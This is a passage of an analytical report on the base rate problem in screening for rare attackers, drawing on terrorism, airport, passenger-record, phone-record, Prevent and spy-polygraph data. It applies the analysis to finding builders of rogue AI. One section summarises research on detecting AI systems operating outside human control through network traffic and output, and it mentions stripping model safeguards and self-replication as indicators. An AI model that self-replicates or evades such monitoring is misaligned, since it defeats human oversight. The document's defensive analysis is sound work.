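Evidence on mental disorder is also mixed. The Base Rate Study found more diagnosed disorders among lone-actor terrorists than among its respondents. However, a systematic review, *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour*, found that rates among terrorists in general were close to those in the general population. Lone actors had higher rates than other terrorists, but their rates were still broadly as expected for the public.

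Many attackers don't fit the usual picture of a troubled loner, and a profile based on that picture would miss many of them. Clemmow, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Disaggregating Lone-actor Grievance-fuelled Violence*, sorted 68 American lone-actor terrorists and 115 mass murderers into groups by their background. Nearly half of the terrorists fell into a group the researchers called stable. None of its members had experienced chronic stress, only 7 percent had been to prison, and 11 percent were unemployed. *Analyzing person-exposure patterns in lone-actor terrorism* (2020) also describes a "solitary" pattern that lacks the common indicators of a propensity for terrorism.

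### Telling others beforehand

Attackers often tell a third party, such as a friend or an online audience, that they intend to do harm. Threat assessors call this leakage. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes a study of 111 lone-actor terrorists in which at least 77 percent had leaked their intentions. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, also found that lone actors had often announced their intent, and reported that 34 percent had shown a change in behaviour.

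The rate of leakage depends on how broadly it is defined. Of the 55 people in the study by Schuurman and colleagues, 86 percent had communicated radical or extremist convictions to others, and 58 percent had given others the idea that they were involved in suspicious and potentially violent activities. Only 26 percent had revealed a specific intention, such as a plan to kill a particular person. The study may overstate leakage because the researchers mostly chose cases with rich information about the preparations, and an attacker who told nobody would usually leave less information behind.

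An investigator who hears a threat needs to know what share of people who make threats carry them out. Schuurman and colleagues point out that far more people make threats than act on them. In the Base Rate Study, 7.8 percent of respondents said they had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence, and 22.6 percent knew of someone with an extremist ideology.

These figures count witnesses, and no survey has measured how many people made the threats. In a population of 10 million, 7.8 percent would be 780,000 witnesses. If each person who made a threat had 10 witnesses, there would be 78,000 such people. If the population contained 10 attackers and eight of them made threats, about 1 in 10,000 of the people who made threats would be an attacker. If each person instead had a thousand witnesses, as might happen with online posts, the figure would rise to about 1 in 100. Threats are therefore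 worth more attention than most other behaviour, but how much more depends on how many people make them.

Even a direct threat to the intended victim can be a poor guide to who will attack. Guldimann and Meloy describe a comparison of 33 North American attackers with 23 people whom the authorities had worried about and successfully managed. The attackers were less likely to have made a direct threat, so the absence of one does not show that a person is safe. The difference between the groups may be partly because a threat brings in the police, who then prevent the attack, which puts the person in the second group.

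Leakage is also least useful against careful people. Only 26 percent of the 55 lone actors had tried to keep their plots secret, but Schuurman and colleagues thought those who did so and avoided leakage, such as the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, were among the most dangerous. Robert Bowers, who attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, had posted often on the social network Gab, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* counts only one of his posts as leakage, and he made it one minute before the attack.

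To reduce false alarms, Schuurman and colleagues looked for evidence that a person had both the motive to attack and the means. Some preparations are much more revealing than others. In their cases, 71 percent of the explosives had been made for violence, but only 47 percent of the firearms had been bought for an attack. The other gun owners were hunters, sport shooters, ordinary criminals or people fascinated by weapons. A homemade bomb is therefore stronger evidence of a planned attack than a receipt for a rifle, especially where rifles are easy to buy legally.

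### Tools for assessing terrorists

Police, prison staff and psychologists use checklists to judge whether a particular person might commit terrorist violence. The best known include TRAP-18, VERA-2R and ERG22+. These tools guide a trained assessor's judgement rather than applying a fixed formula. TRAP-18 lists eight warning behaviours, such as leakage, preparing an attack and a growing fixation on a cause, and ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a failed career. Guldimann and Meloy (Meloy developed the tool) propose that a single warning behaviour should trigger active intervention, such as an interview, and that someone with only the longer-term characteristics should usually be monitored.

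It is unclear how well any of these tools predicts violence. In *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025) searched for studies published up to the end of 2021 and found 20 that qualified. None had assessed people and then tracked who became violent. TRAP-18 was the only tool with studies comparing the scores of radicalised people who had committed violence with those of radicalised people who had not.

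Across four such studies, with 238 people in total, TRAP-18 scores had a correlation of 0.62 with violence, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Established tools for predicting violence and reoffending by ordinary offenders have correlations of only about 0.30 to 0.48, and Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues took the unusually high figure for TRAP-18 as a reason for caution. Researchers who already know that someone carried out an attack may unintentionally score that person higher. The samples were small, and the individual results ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. The highest came from a study of 44 people, only two of whom had committed extremist violence. TRAP-18's developer, who may earn royalties from it, is an author of most of the studies that test it.

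One of the four studies applied TRAP-18 to 58 American "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority. Guldimann and Meloy report that it correctly classified 76 percent of them as violent or nonviolent. If the errors were equally common in both groups, the likelihood ratio was about 3. The task was easier than searching a population, because 30 of the 58 people had been violent. Someone who labelled everybody violent would have been right 52 percent of the time.

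There is even less evidence on the other two tools. When researchers applied VERA, the predecessor of VERA-2R, to five notorious attackers, most of its items about extremist attitudes fitted them. That doesn't show how many peaceful people the items would also fit. An indicator also can't help assessors much if they can't agree on whether it is present. Two experienced researchers who used ERG22+ to rate the same 50 cases agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But when 33 trained practitioners rated two cases, their agreement was only 0.47 on one and 0.59 on the other.

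Better research alone might not produce a tool accurate enough to search a population. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a tool for ordinary violent offenders, has been tested for much longer. According to Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues, a randomly chosen person who becomes violent has a 74 percent chance of scoring higher on it than a randomly chosen person who does not. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 10 percent of the harmless people would catch about 36 percent of the violent ones, compared with 80 percent for the weaker of the two imaginary tests for builders, which had the same false alarm rate.

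These tools were designed to assess people who have already come to attention, among whom danger is much more common, and it is fairer to judge them on that use. If 1 in 20 of those people is dangerous, a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the chance to about 1 in 7 for someone the tool flags, which could justify an interview or an offer of help. Guldimann and Meloy themselves write that the very low base rate of terrorist attacks makes accurate prediction impossible, and they recommend managing worrying behaviour without trying to predict who will attack. An assessor who does this will usually not find out whether an attack would have happened otherwise.

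### Candidate indicators for builders of rogue AI

An agency looking for people who might build rogue AI would probably start with four indicators: buying large amounts of computing power, removing a model's safeguards, asking about self-replication, and saying that AI should replace people. Many people have ordinary reasons to do each of these things, as they do to buy a rifle but not to build a bomb.

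**Large purchases of computing power** come from AI start-ups, universities, film studios, drug researchers and cryptocurrency miners. They also come from safety testers, who have to run powerful models to find out what those models can do. A large purchase shows that the buyer has money and a demanding project. But a reckless artist who wants to release a small self-sustaining agent might need no more computing power than a hobbyist.

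**Removing a model's safeguards** is common among people who download open-weight models. Hobbyists do it because they dislike refusals, and novelists because they want a model that will write convincing villains. Security testers want help with attacks their clients have authorised. Safety researchers do it to find out how easily others could. Anyone can then download the altered model, so far more people use such models than do the technical work of altering them.

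**Questions about self-replication** are part of safety testing, since testers can hardly find out whether a model can copy itself without asking it to try. Students encounter a milder form of self-replication in an old programming exercise, writing a program that prints its own code. Science fiction writers need plausible escapes for their plots. Entrepreneurs who build self-sustaining agents, such as the creator of Automaton, ask because they want replication to work, and most would say they mean no harm.

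**Saying that AI should replace people** can express a philosophical position, and respected computer scientists such as Richard Sutton have argued for something close to it. Others say it as a joke, to provoke, or out of despair about humanity. Someone who releases a dangerous agent through carelessness may not believe it.

Some of these indicators could still be more informative than those in the terrorism survey, because fewer people show them. Suppose that only 1 person in 10,000 ever asks a model how it could copy itself to other computers. The likelihood ratio could then be as high as 10,000. In a population of 10 million with 10 builders, an agency would have a list of about 1,000 people, which is short enough to check, and up to 1 in 100 of them would be builders. But the figure of 1 in 100 assumes that every builder asks the question where somebody can see it, and a builder who runs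 an open-weight model at home would not have to send the question to any company.

Nobody seems to have studied the base rates of these behaviours. Such a study would be fairly cheap, since researchers could survey programmers, writers and other AI users without having to find anyone building rogue AI. It would put an upper limit on how useful each indicator could be and show which ones are too common to help, but it could not show how many builders of rogue AI share the less common behaviours.

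One way to avoid flagging harmless people is to watch AI systems instead of their makers. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how public information could help detect AI systems operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and digital investigations. The specialists had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the cloud providers that run powerful models. They found a system's output the most reliable behavioural sign, for instance if it did far more than a task required or showed state-level sophistication in pursuing a trivial goal. Monitors can check both traffic and output without working out what anyone intends, but they can detect a system this way only after someone has built it. Bollinger and colleagues caution that nobody has validated their methods against real incidents,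 because none had been confirmed by June 2026. They also note that outsiders can see less when a system runs entirely on its owner's machines.

### Training a profile without cases

Programs that learn to classify people usually need examples of each group. There are no confirmed builders of rogue AI, so a program can only flag people who behave unusually. That approach produced far too many false alarms in the intrusion detection systems Axelsson reviewed.

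The first few cases would be of limited help in identifying warning signs. Suppose investigators caught three builders and compared them on 200 traits, each found in half the population. By chance alone, all three would have about 25 of the traits, and any of these could look like a warning sign. Lone-actor research has a milder form of this problem. Schuurman and colleagues coded 198 variables for 55 people and noted that the field's indicators had come to outnumber its subjects.

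Testing the profile would require cases that its designers had not used to develop it. If it flagged three out of three new builders, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 37 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If it flagged 10 out of 10, that lower bound would rise to only 74 percent.

Researchers of rare attacks go back decades to collect enough cases. Gill, Horgan and colleagues point out in *Indicators of Lone Actor Violent Events* that most studies do not check whether indicators hold throughout such long periods. They compared violent lone actors from 1990 to 2005 with those from 2006 to 2013 and found no significant differences in social and demographic traits. That is some reassurance about traits such as age and education. But AI tools change within months, and a profile based on the software that builders used in one year could be out of date the next.

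An agency could borrow cases from elsewhere, most obviously from terrorism. A profile based on terrorists would tend to match men with criminal records and radical friends, and there is no evidence that builders of rogue AI would be like that. ChaosGPT's maker is the nearest thing to a real example, but a profile based on that one person would match people who publicly instruct a weak agent to destroy humanity. The agency could also ask volunteers to play builders in an exercise, but they would do what they or the organisers imagine builders do, so catching them would show only that the profile matches those guesses.

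## How well has terrorism screening worked?

Since the September 11, 2001 attacks, governments have screened air passengers, phone users and schoolchildren for signs of terrorism, and some have published the results. These programmes are the closest real test of a search for people who might build rogue AI. Their task was easier, because there were many real attackers to study.

Some programmes screen everyone who does something ordinary, such as boarding a plane. Others assess individuals after a teacher, relative or colleague reports them.

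### Watching passengers at airports

In 2003 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing SPOT, short for Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques. Pairs of officers watched the queues at airport checkpoints, chatted briefly with passengers and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. TSA thought an officer could assess an average passenger in less than 30 seconds. Anyone whose points exceeded a threshold faced about 13 minutes of questions and searches. If their points then exceeded a second threshold, or a document looked forged, the officers called the police. By March 2010 TSA had about 3,000 of these officers, at a cost of $212 million a year.

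About 2 billion passengers boarded planes at SPOT airports between May 2004 and August 2008, according to *Aviation Security* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Officers flagged 151,943 of them, or about 1 in 13,000, and sent 14,104 of these to the police, who arrested 1,083. The largest group of those arrested, 427 people, were in the country illegally. Others had outstanding warrants, forged documents or drugs. TSA officials did not identify a direct link to terrorism, or a threat to aviation, in any of these cases.

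If any arrest counts as a success, SPOT's precision was 0.7 percent, or 1 flag in 140. No flag is known to have identified a terrorist. Some could have, because a terrorist who talked his way past the officers would have been recorded as a false alarm.

GAO also looked for misses and found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in six terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. One boarded a plane at Newark in August 2008 on his way to Pakistan, where he trained for an attack on the New York subway. Counting all 23 trips as failures would be unfair, since someone flying to a training camp is not about to attack the plane and may not be especially nervous. But even if officers had flagged these travellers every time, only about 1 flag in 6,600 would have been correct.

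TSA (2010) defended the programme in a reply to the audit. It said its officers had spotted illegal activities that led to more than 1,800 arrests, and gave as its best example a passenger found with explosive components at Orlando airport in 2008. It also described SPOT as a deterrent. GAO agreed that deterrence is hard to measure, but noted that without scientific validation nobody could tell whether officers had done better than they would have by stopping passengers at random.

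The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, commissioned a study comparing SPOT with random screening. Officers at 43 airports screened 71,589 passengers chosen at random and 23,265 chosen by the SPOT method. The study, finished in April 2011, concluded that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the definition. High-risk passengers were those who carried forged documents or seriously prohibited items, or whom the police arrested.

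GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) lists several flaws in this comparison. The officers knew which passengers SPOT had selected, so they may have searched them more thoroughly. Passengers selected by SPOT also began the second stage with points already counted against them, while those selected at random had few or none. Officers called the police when a passenger in either group reached the same total, so the SPOT group was more likely to meet a police officer and therefore to be arrested. At one airport, staff called out numbers that felt random instead of following the random procedure. Some airports also left out passengers they thought it unreasonable to search, which may have made SPOT look less effective by removing potentially low-risk people from the random group.

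Suppose, though, that the highest figure was right and applied to terrorists as well as to people with forged documents. If one passenger in a million were a terrorist, about 1 flag in 19,000 would be correct. SPOT officers flagged 1 passenger in 13,000, so if they flagged terrorists 52 times as often, they would still catch only about 0.4 percent of them. The chance of flagging any of the 16 alleged plotters on any of their 23 trips would have been about 9 percent. Their trips are good evidence that a programme which flags so few people can't protect an airport by itself, but they do little to show that the indicators were useless.

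Other evidence cast doubt on the indicators. GAO reviewed research covering more than 400 studies, which found that people who judge from behaviour whether someone is lying are right about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If they are equally accurate with liars and honest people, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the indicators were open to interpretation. Some officers flagged 26 passengers in 160 hours of work, while at least 76 flagged nobody in two years.

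The arrest rate hardly changed in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, when officers at 49 airports flagged about 61,000 passengers and the police arrested 365 of them, or 0.6 percent. Air marshals had passed 50 to 60 SPOT cases to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA officials said those agencies rarely, if ever, told them the outcome. Some of these cases could have been successes that TSA never heard about.

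The department rejected GAO's advice to limit SPOT's funding and called part of GAO's statistical analysis misleading. TSA later cut the funding anyway and shortened its list of indicators to 36. It cited 178 sources in support of the new list, but GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found valid evidence in only three of them, which supported eight of the indicators. Many of the other sources were news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites.

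Another TSA programme, Quiet Skies, flagged passengers for air marshals to follow. Homeland Security secretary Kristi Noem ended it in June 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), she said it had cost $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist. She also accused the previous administration of using it against political opponents. *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2025) called that accusation a lie. Noem's statement is weaker evidence than an audit, but she headed the department that ran the programme.

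### Matching passenger records

European governments use airline booking records to screen passengers. Under a 2016 EU law, airlines send the authorities these passenger name records, which include names, itineraries, contact details, means of payment and baggage information (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022). In Germany, a program compares the records with police databases and with patterns meant to pick out suspicious journeys. Staff at the Federal Criminal Police Office then check every hit and pass the confirmed ones to the border police or customs.

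Checking names against a police database differs from SPOT because the police already want the people listed, so the program only has to match a name. Even so, most early hits were wrong. According to the MPs' introduction to a Deutscher Bundestag paper, which cites the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, 99.7 percent of hits in the system's first months were unusable. *EU PNR Directive* (2022) reports that staff discarded about 98 percent of hits in 2019, 93 percent in 2020 and 88 percent in 2021. False matches typically came from similar spellings, missing dates of birth and names converted from other alphabets.

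The problem extended beyond Germany. In its 2022 judgment, which upheld the law but narrowed its use, the EU court noted that human reviewers had rejected at least five out of six automated matches across the EU in 2018 and 2019. At most about 17 percent of the matches were therefore correct, even though the program was searching for specific people by name.

Germany's screening of airline passengers has since improved. Deutscher Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) gives government figures for 2024, when reviewers confirmed 89,982 of 214,240 cases and discarded the other 58 percent. Part of the improvement may come from a change in counting, because the newer figures combine repeated hits on one passenger's flight into a single case.

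The figures for 2025, from Deutscher Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), show what happened at each step:

| Step | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 176,893,553 |
| Cases created by the program | 247,042 |
| Cases confirmed by human review | 100,406 |
| Confirmed cases about wanted objects | 76,204 |
| Wanted people whom officers met and identified | 12,819 |
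| Arrests among those people | 1,556 |

About three quarters of the confirmed cases involved a wanted object, such as a stolen passport, and the government has no figures on their outcomes. About 5 percent of the program's cases led officers to a wanted person, and 0.6 percent led to an arrest. This is useful to the police, who found thousands of people they were already looking for. Nobody can calculate the system's precision for terrorism, because the government does not break the figures down by offence.

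The patterns are much closer to a profile for finding people who might build rogue AI, because they are meant to find unknown suspects rather than recognise known ones. *A cautious green light for technology-driven mass surveillance*, a commentary on the EU case, says they are meant to conjure up "new suspicions". Germany had 83 patterns in use in October 2025. The border police had requested 53 and customs 27, which suggests that most concern smuggling and illegal entry. The patterns produced 4,615 cases in 2025, less than 2 percent of the total, and the published figures do not show how many of these reviewers confirmed. After years of operation, there is still no public evidence on whether the patterns work.

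Austria's early results were worse than Germany's recent ones. The campaign group epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* reports that in the first months of 2019 the Austrian system processed 7.6 million records and produced about 490 hits a day. Staff confirmed 51 matches in that period, which is between 1 in 700 and 1 in 1,000 hits, depending on the day the count began. Airport officers acted on 30 of them. The interior ministry later told the Austrian Parliament that the unit that passes on the hits generally does not learn whether they helped an investigation.

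Defenders of the system mostly point to individual cases. The European Commission illustrated its review of the law with examples from national authorities. Such examples can show that passenger records sometimes help, but they can't show how often the records help or how many terrorists flew without causing a hit.

### Searching phone records

After 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. An analyst would start with a number linked to a suspected terrorist and look up its contacts, then their contacts, then the contacts of those contacts. If each phone had 100 different contacts, these three steps would reach about a million phones. Almost all of their owners would be harmless, so appearing in the results was extremely weak evidence against anyone.

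When Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, officials defended it by saying NSA surveillance had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots and similar events. Most of these involved a different programme, aimed at foreigners abroad. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could read classified files, examined about a dozen cases in which phone records had played a part. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

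The board found one case in seven years in which the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a taxi driver in San Diego who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might well have found him without the programme.

The board's review is the best evidence on secret successes, because the board could check claims that outsiders had to take on trust. Most of those claims did not hold up. Two of the board's five members objected to counting only disrupted plots. They argued that the records also helped analysts rule out American links to a foreign plot, which can save investigators time when an attack may be close. This benefit is real, but it comes from following the contacts of known suspects, not from picking dangerous strangers out of a population.

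Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a smaller one, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for those it needed. In 2020 the board reported that the new version had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. In one case the FBI looked into a person and dropped the matter, and in the other it opened an investigation.

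The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had considered such methods more generally in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It distinguished searches that start from a known suspect, like those of the phone records, from searches for patterns that might reveal an unknown one. It had much less confidence in pattern searches, for much the same reasons as Schneier and also because terrorists can change their behaviour.

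The committee thought that patterns found by data mining could help people decide where to use scarce investigators, the same use that Schneier's critics defended. But it opposed arresting or searching anyone because of a pattern alone, and it wanted agencies to show that a programme worked before they deployed it. It also found no scientific consensus that behaviour detection methods like those in SPOT, which TSA was already running at airports across the country, were ready for counterterrorism.

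### What the FBI does with tips

The FBI receives reports from the public, local police, companies and foreign governments. Under rules introduced in 2008, an agent can respond to a report by opening an assessment, which requires a legitimate purpose but no evidence that the person reported has done anything wrong. The agent can search databases, interview people and watch the person in public. If the assessment produces grounds for suspicion, the FBI can open a preliminary or full investigation, which allows more intrusive methods.

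In the two years from March 2009, FBI agents opened 42,888 assessments to find out whether people or groups were terrorists or spies, according to figures Charlie Savage of The New York Times obtained in 2011. Of these, 1,986 had led to an investigation, or about 1 in 22. The others had not turned up enough to go further, though some were probably still open.

The FBI's precision in finding real terrorists and spies was presumably lower than 1 in 22, because many people under investigation turn out to be harmless. Agents also cleared some people who were dangerous. In 2011 Russia's security service warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived near Boston. Agents interviewed him and his parents, found no link to terrorism and closed the assessment within months. In 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. The FBI also investigated Omar Mateen for ten months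 after his co-workers reported remarks about terrorist groups, and closed the case in 2014. Two years later he killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando.

In a 2020 audit, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had also closed assessments or investigations of several other attackers, and criticised weaknesses in how it had handled them. Better procedures might have caught some of these people. But agents made tens of thousands of decisions, nearly all about people who would never attack anyone, and even a very good investigator would sometimes clear someone who later did.

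### Prevent and the Southport attack

Britain's Prevent programme tries to reach people before they commit a crime. Since 2015, schools, hospitals, prisons and local councils in England and Wales have had a legal duty to help stop people from being drawn into terrorism. A teacher worried about a pupil can refer the pupil to Prevent. Specialist police officers assess the referral and may send it to a panel of local officials called Channel. If the panel adopts the case, it offers help such as mentoring, which the person can refuse.

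In the year to March 2025, the Home Office counted 8,778 referrals, 27 percent more than the year before and the most since records began. Channel adopted 1,472 cases, or 17 percent. More than a third of the people referred were between 11 and 15 years old. In 56 percent of referrals, officials identified no ideology.

Many of the remaining 83 percent needed some other kind of help and got it from another service, so the group as a whole should not be counted as false alarms. The 1,472 adopted cases were people a panel thought were at risk of being drawn into terrorism, which does not make them terrorists, and nobody can check what would have happened without the mentor. British ministers credit the programme with turning thousands of people away from extremism. But most people in Channel would presumably never have attacked anyone anyway, so the number who leave it and stay peaceful does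 not measure how many attacks it prevented.

The programme's best-known failure is the case of Axel Rudakubana. On July 29, 2024, at age 17, he attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in the north of England, with a knife. He killed three girls and tried to kill ten other people. His schools had referred him to Prevent three times. The first referral, in December 2019, came after he searched for school shootings on a school computer at age 13. The second, in February 2021, concerned social media posts about the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi. The third came two months later, after a teacher saw that he had been reading about a terrorist attack in London. Officers closed the case each time without sending it to Channel.

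A review the government published in February 2025 concluded that the officers had closed Rudakubana's case too early and that he should have gone to Channel. It found that they had paid too much attention to his lack of a clear ideology and too little to his fascination with violence. His teachers had noticed the danger and reported it, so the miss happened at the assessment stage. Prevent's definition of its target also contributed, because the programme was looking for future terrorists and prosecutors never established that he had a terrorist motive. He would have been an obvious candidate for a programme looking for anyone likely to commit mass murder.

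A wider definition would produce more false alarms. In the year to March 2025, about 4,900 referrals had no identified ideology. If Channel had adopted all of them, its caseload would have been several times larger, and very few of the people added would have been future killers. A fascination with school shootings is alarming in a 13-year-old, but Prevent's figures do not show how many others share it and grow out of it.

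Taking on a case doesn't guarantee that Prevent will stop an attack either. Ali Harbi Ali's school referred him in 2014, and Prevent's Channel programme took him on. He met a mentor once, and officials closed his case in 2015. In 2021 he murdered the member of parliament David Amess. Cases like these become public because they end in murder, so researchers can list some of Prevent's misses but can't compare them with the attacks it prevented.

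### How foiled plots came to light

Another way to judge these methods is to look at how the authorities first learned of plots that failed. In *Building on Clues* (2010), Kevin Strom, John Hollywood and colleagues studied 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, of which 68 were foiled. In more than 80 percent of the foiled plots, the first clue came from the public or from law enforcement. Some clues came from people who knew the plotters, and others from police investigating something else, such as a robbery.

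Peter Bergen, David Sterman and colleagues studied 225 people in the United States who were charged with jihadist terrorism or died before trial (*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, 2014). Most of the investigations began with traditional methods, such as informants and tips from families and communities. The NSA's bulk phone records appeared to have helped start at most 1.8 percent of the investigations, or about four cases.

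Both studies rely mainly on public records, which is a serious limitation. Intelligence agencies sometimes hide a secret source by letting the police "discover" a suspect in an ordinary way. Bergen and colleagues could not tell how the investigation had begun in more than a quarter of their cases. If secret surveillance had started all of these, it would have been about as important as informants and tips. The oversight board's review makes that unlikely for phone records, since its members saw the classified files and found almost nothing.

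The studies also leave out undiscovered plots and plotters who gave up. Some of the foiled plots may never have become attacks, especially where an undercover informant supplied the plan or a fake bomb. Counting these plots inflates the apparent success of informants more than that of relatives who call the police.

### Mass screening and tips compared

The programmes with usable counts produced the following results:

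| Programme | Flags or reports | Counted as a result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT, 2004–2008 | 151,943 | 1,083 arrests | 0.7% |
| SPOT, 2011–2012 | about 61,000 | 365 arrests | 0.6% |
| German passenger records, 2025 | 247,042 | 12,819 wanted people found | 5.2% |
| FBI assessments, 2009–2011 | 42,888 | 1,986 investigations opened | 4.6% |
| Prevent, year to March 2025 | 8,778 | 1,472 cases adopted | 17% |

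The percentages don't rank the programs fairly, because an arrest is a stricter test than an official's decision to look further. None of them measures how many of the people flagged were terrorists. Prevent looks far more precise than SPOT by its own standard, but its panels could raise its share to 100 percent by adopting every case.

The better argument for tips is that they raise the base rate before anyone applies a test. Suppose 10 of the 8,778 people referred to Prevent would otherwise carry out an attack, a base rate of about 1 in 900. An assessor with 80 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false alarm rate would pick out about 885 people, eight of them future attackers. If a program with the same error rates screened 10 million people, 10 of them future attackers, it would also find eight, but it would flag about a million people in total. Mentors or detectives could give some time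 to each person only on the shorter list.

Tips also add information that a screening programme doesn't have. A sister who reports her brother may know that he has stopped seeing his friends, bought chemicals and talked about dying, while an officer who has watched a stranger for 30 seconds knows only that he is sweating. German passenger matching did well for a similar reason, because its wanted lists came from earlier investigations of particular people. The mass programmes achieved least when they had no earlier suspicion to start from.

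But tips only work if someone recognises a danger and is willing to report it. Guldimann and Meloy found that most lone-actor terrorists told somebody of their intentions. Most people also know what a bomb or a threat to kill means, but a family might see nothing alarming in a relative who spends every evening training a model. Colleagues at an AI company would be much better placed to recognise that someone was copying model weights or disabling a safeguard. If people are asked to report vaguer signs, such as odd opinions about AI, they will report far more harmless people, and the base rate among those reported will fall towards that of the general population.

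## How well have insider-threat programmes worked?

Employees who handle secrets, dangerous germs or model weights are the easiest group to profile. Their employer has a complete list of them, owns the computers they use, and may have watched them work for years. They agreed to background checks and monitoring when they took the job. The employer can also respond to a weak suspicion by moving someone to another project, which needs much less evidence than an arrest. The authorities have caught enough spies to study, though nobody has been caught building rogue AI.

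In a small population, false alarms can be few enough to investigate, even though each flag is no more likely to be right. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, one of whom wants to release a dangerous model. A test with 80 percent sensitivity and a 10 percent false alarm rate would flag about 500 harmless people, so only about 1 flag in 600 would be right. With a fair reviewer and 40-hour investigations, as in the staffing example for a population of 10 million, checking the flags would take about 1.4 staff-years and have a 64 percent chance of finding that employee.

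Many companies would commit that much staff time. But if only one company in a hundred employed such a person, the hundred companies would together spend about 140 staff-years for the same 64 percent chance.

### Counting spies

*Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used public sources to study 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947, about three a year. On October 1, 2012, 4,917,751 people held US security clearances, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. At that rate, about one clearance holder in 1.6 million becomes a known spy each year.

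A screening programme looks for everyone currently spying, including people who started years ago. If the average spy is active for five years, about 15 known spies would be active at any moment, or 1 clearance holder in 330,000. If nine out of ten spies are never discovered, the true figure would be about 1 in 33,000.

This is a rough estimate. Some of the 209 never held a clearance, which makes the rate look too high. But many clearance holders never see classified information, and leaving them out would raise the rate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) reported that the cleared population fell by more than 635,000 in fiscal year 2014, and that most of these people had no access to classified information.

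Even in the FBI, spies have been much rarer than one in 1,000, though they may be more common there than in agencies that foreign governments are less keen to penetrate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) counted one major spy, Robert Hanssen, among the perhaps 100,000 agents the FBI had ever employed. Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow, on and off, for more than 20 years. Courts have convicted two other FBI agents of espionage, Richard Miller and Earl Pitts, so three in 100,000 may be a fairer estimate.

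### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner compares the reactions to different questions and infers whether the person is being deceptive. In a criminal investigation the questions can be about a particular event, but in security screening the examiner doesn't know what, if anything, the employee has done, so they have to ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information.

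The National Research Council worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means a randomly chosen liar has a 90 percent chance of looking more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen honest person. The table gives the results at three thresholds. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Share of spies the threshold is set to catch | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent employees flagged | Precision |
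|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | about 1 in 200 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 340 | 1 in 69 |
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |

The strictest threshold correctly classifies 99.5 percent of employees, but eight of the ten spies pass. The same test does far better with criminal suspects. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, the threshold that catches 80 percent of liars flags 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 are guilty.

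The National Research Council thought polygraph screening highly unlikely to reach an accuracy index of 0.90 in practice. It expected screening to flag "at least hundreds" of innocent people for each spy or terrorist caught if the base rate was 1 in 1,000 or lower. An appendix, the National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, gives the figures behind this estimate. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a test set to catch 80 percent of spies produces 208 false alarms for each spy caught if its accuracy index is 0.90, 452 if it is 0.80 and 741 if it is 0.60. With an index of 0.80, a stricter threshold cuts the number from 452 to 104 but catches only 20 percent of spies.

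All these figures are based on far more spies than the record suggests. If 15 of the 4.9 million clearance holders were spies and the government gave every holder the test with an index of 0.90, the test would flag 12 spies and about 790,000 innocent people, or about 65,000 innocent people for each spy caught.

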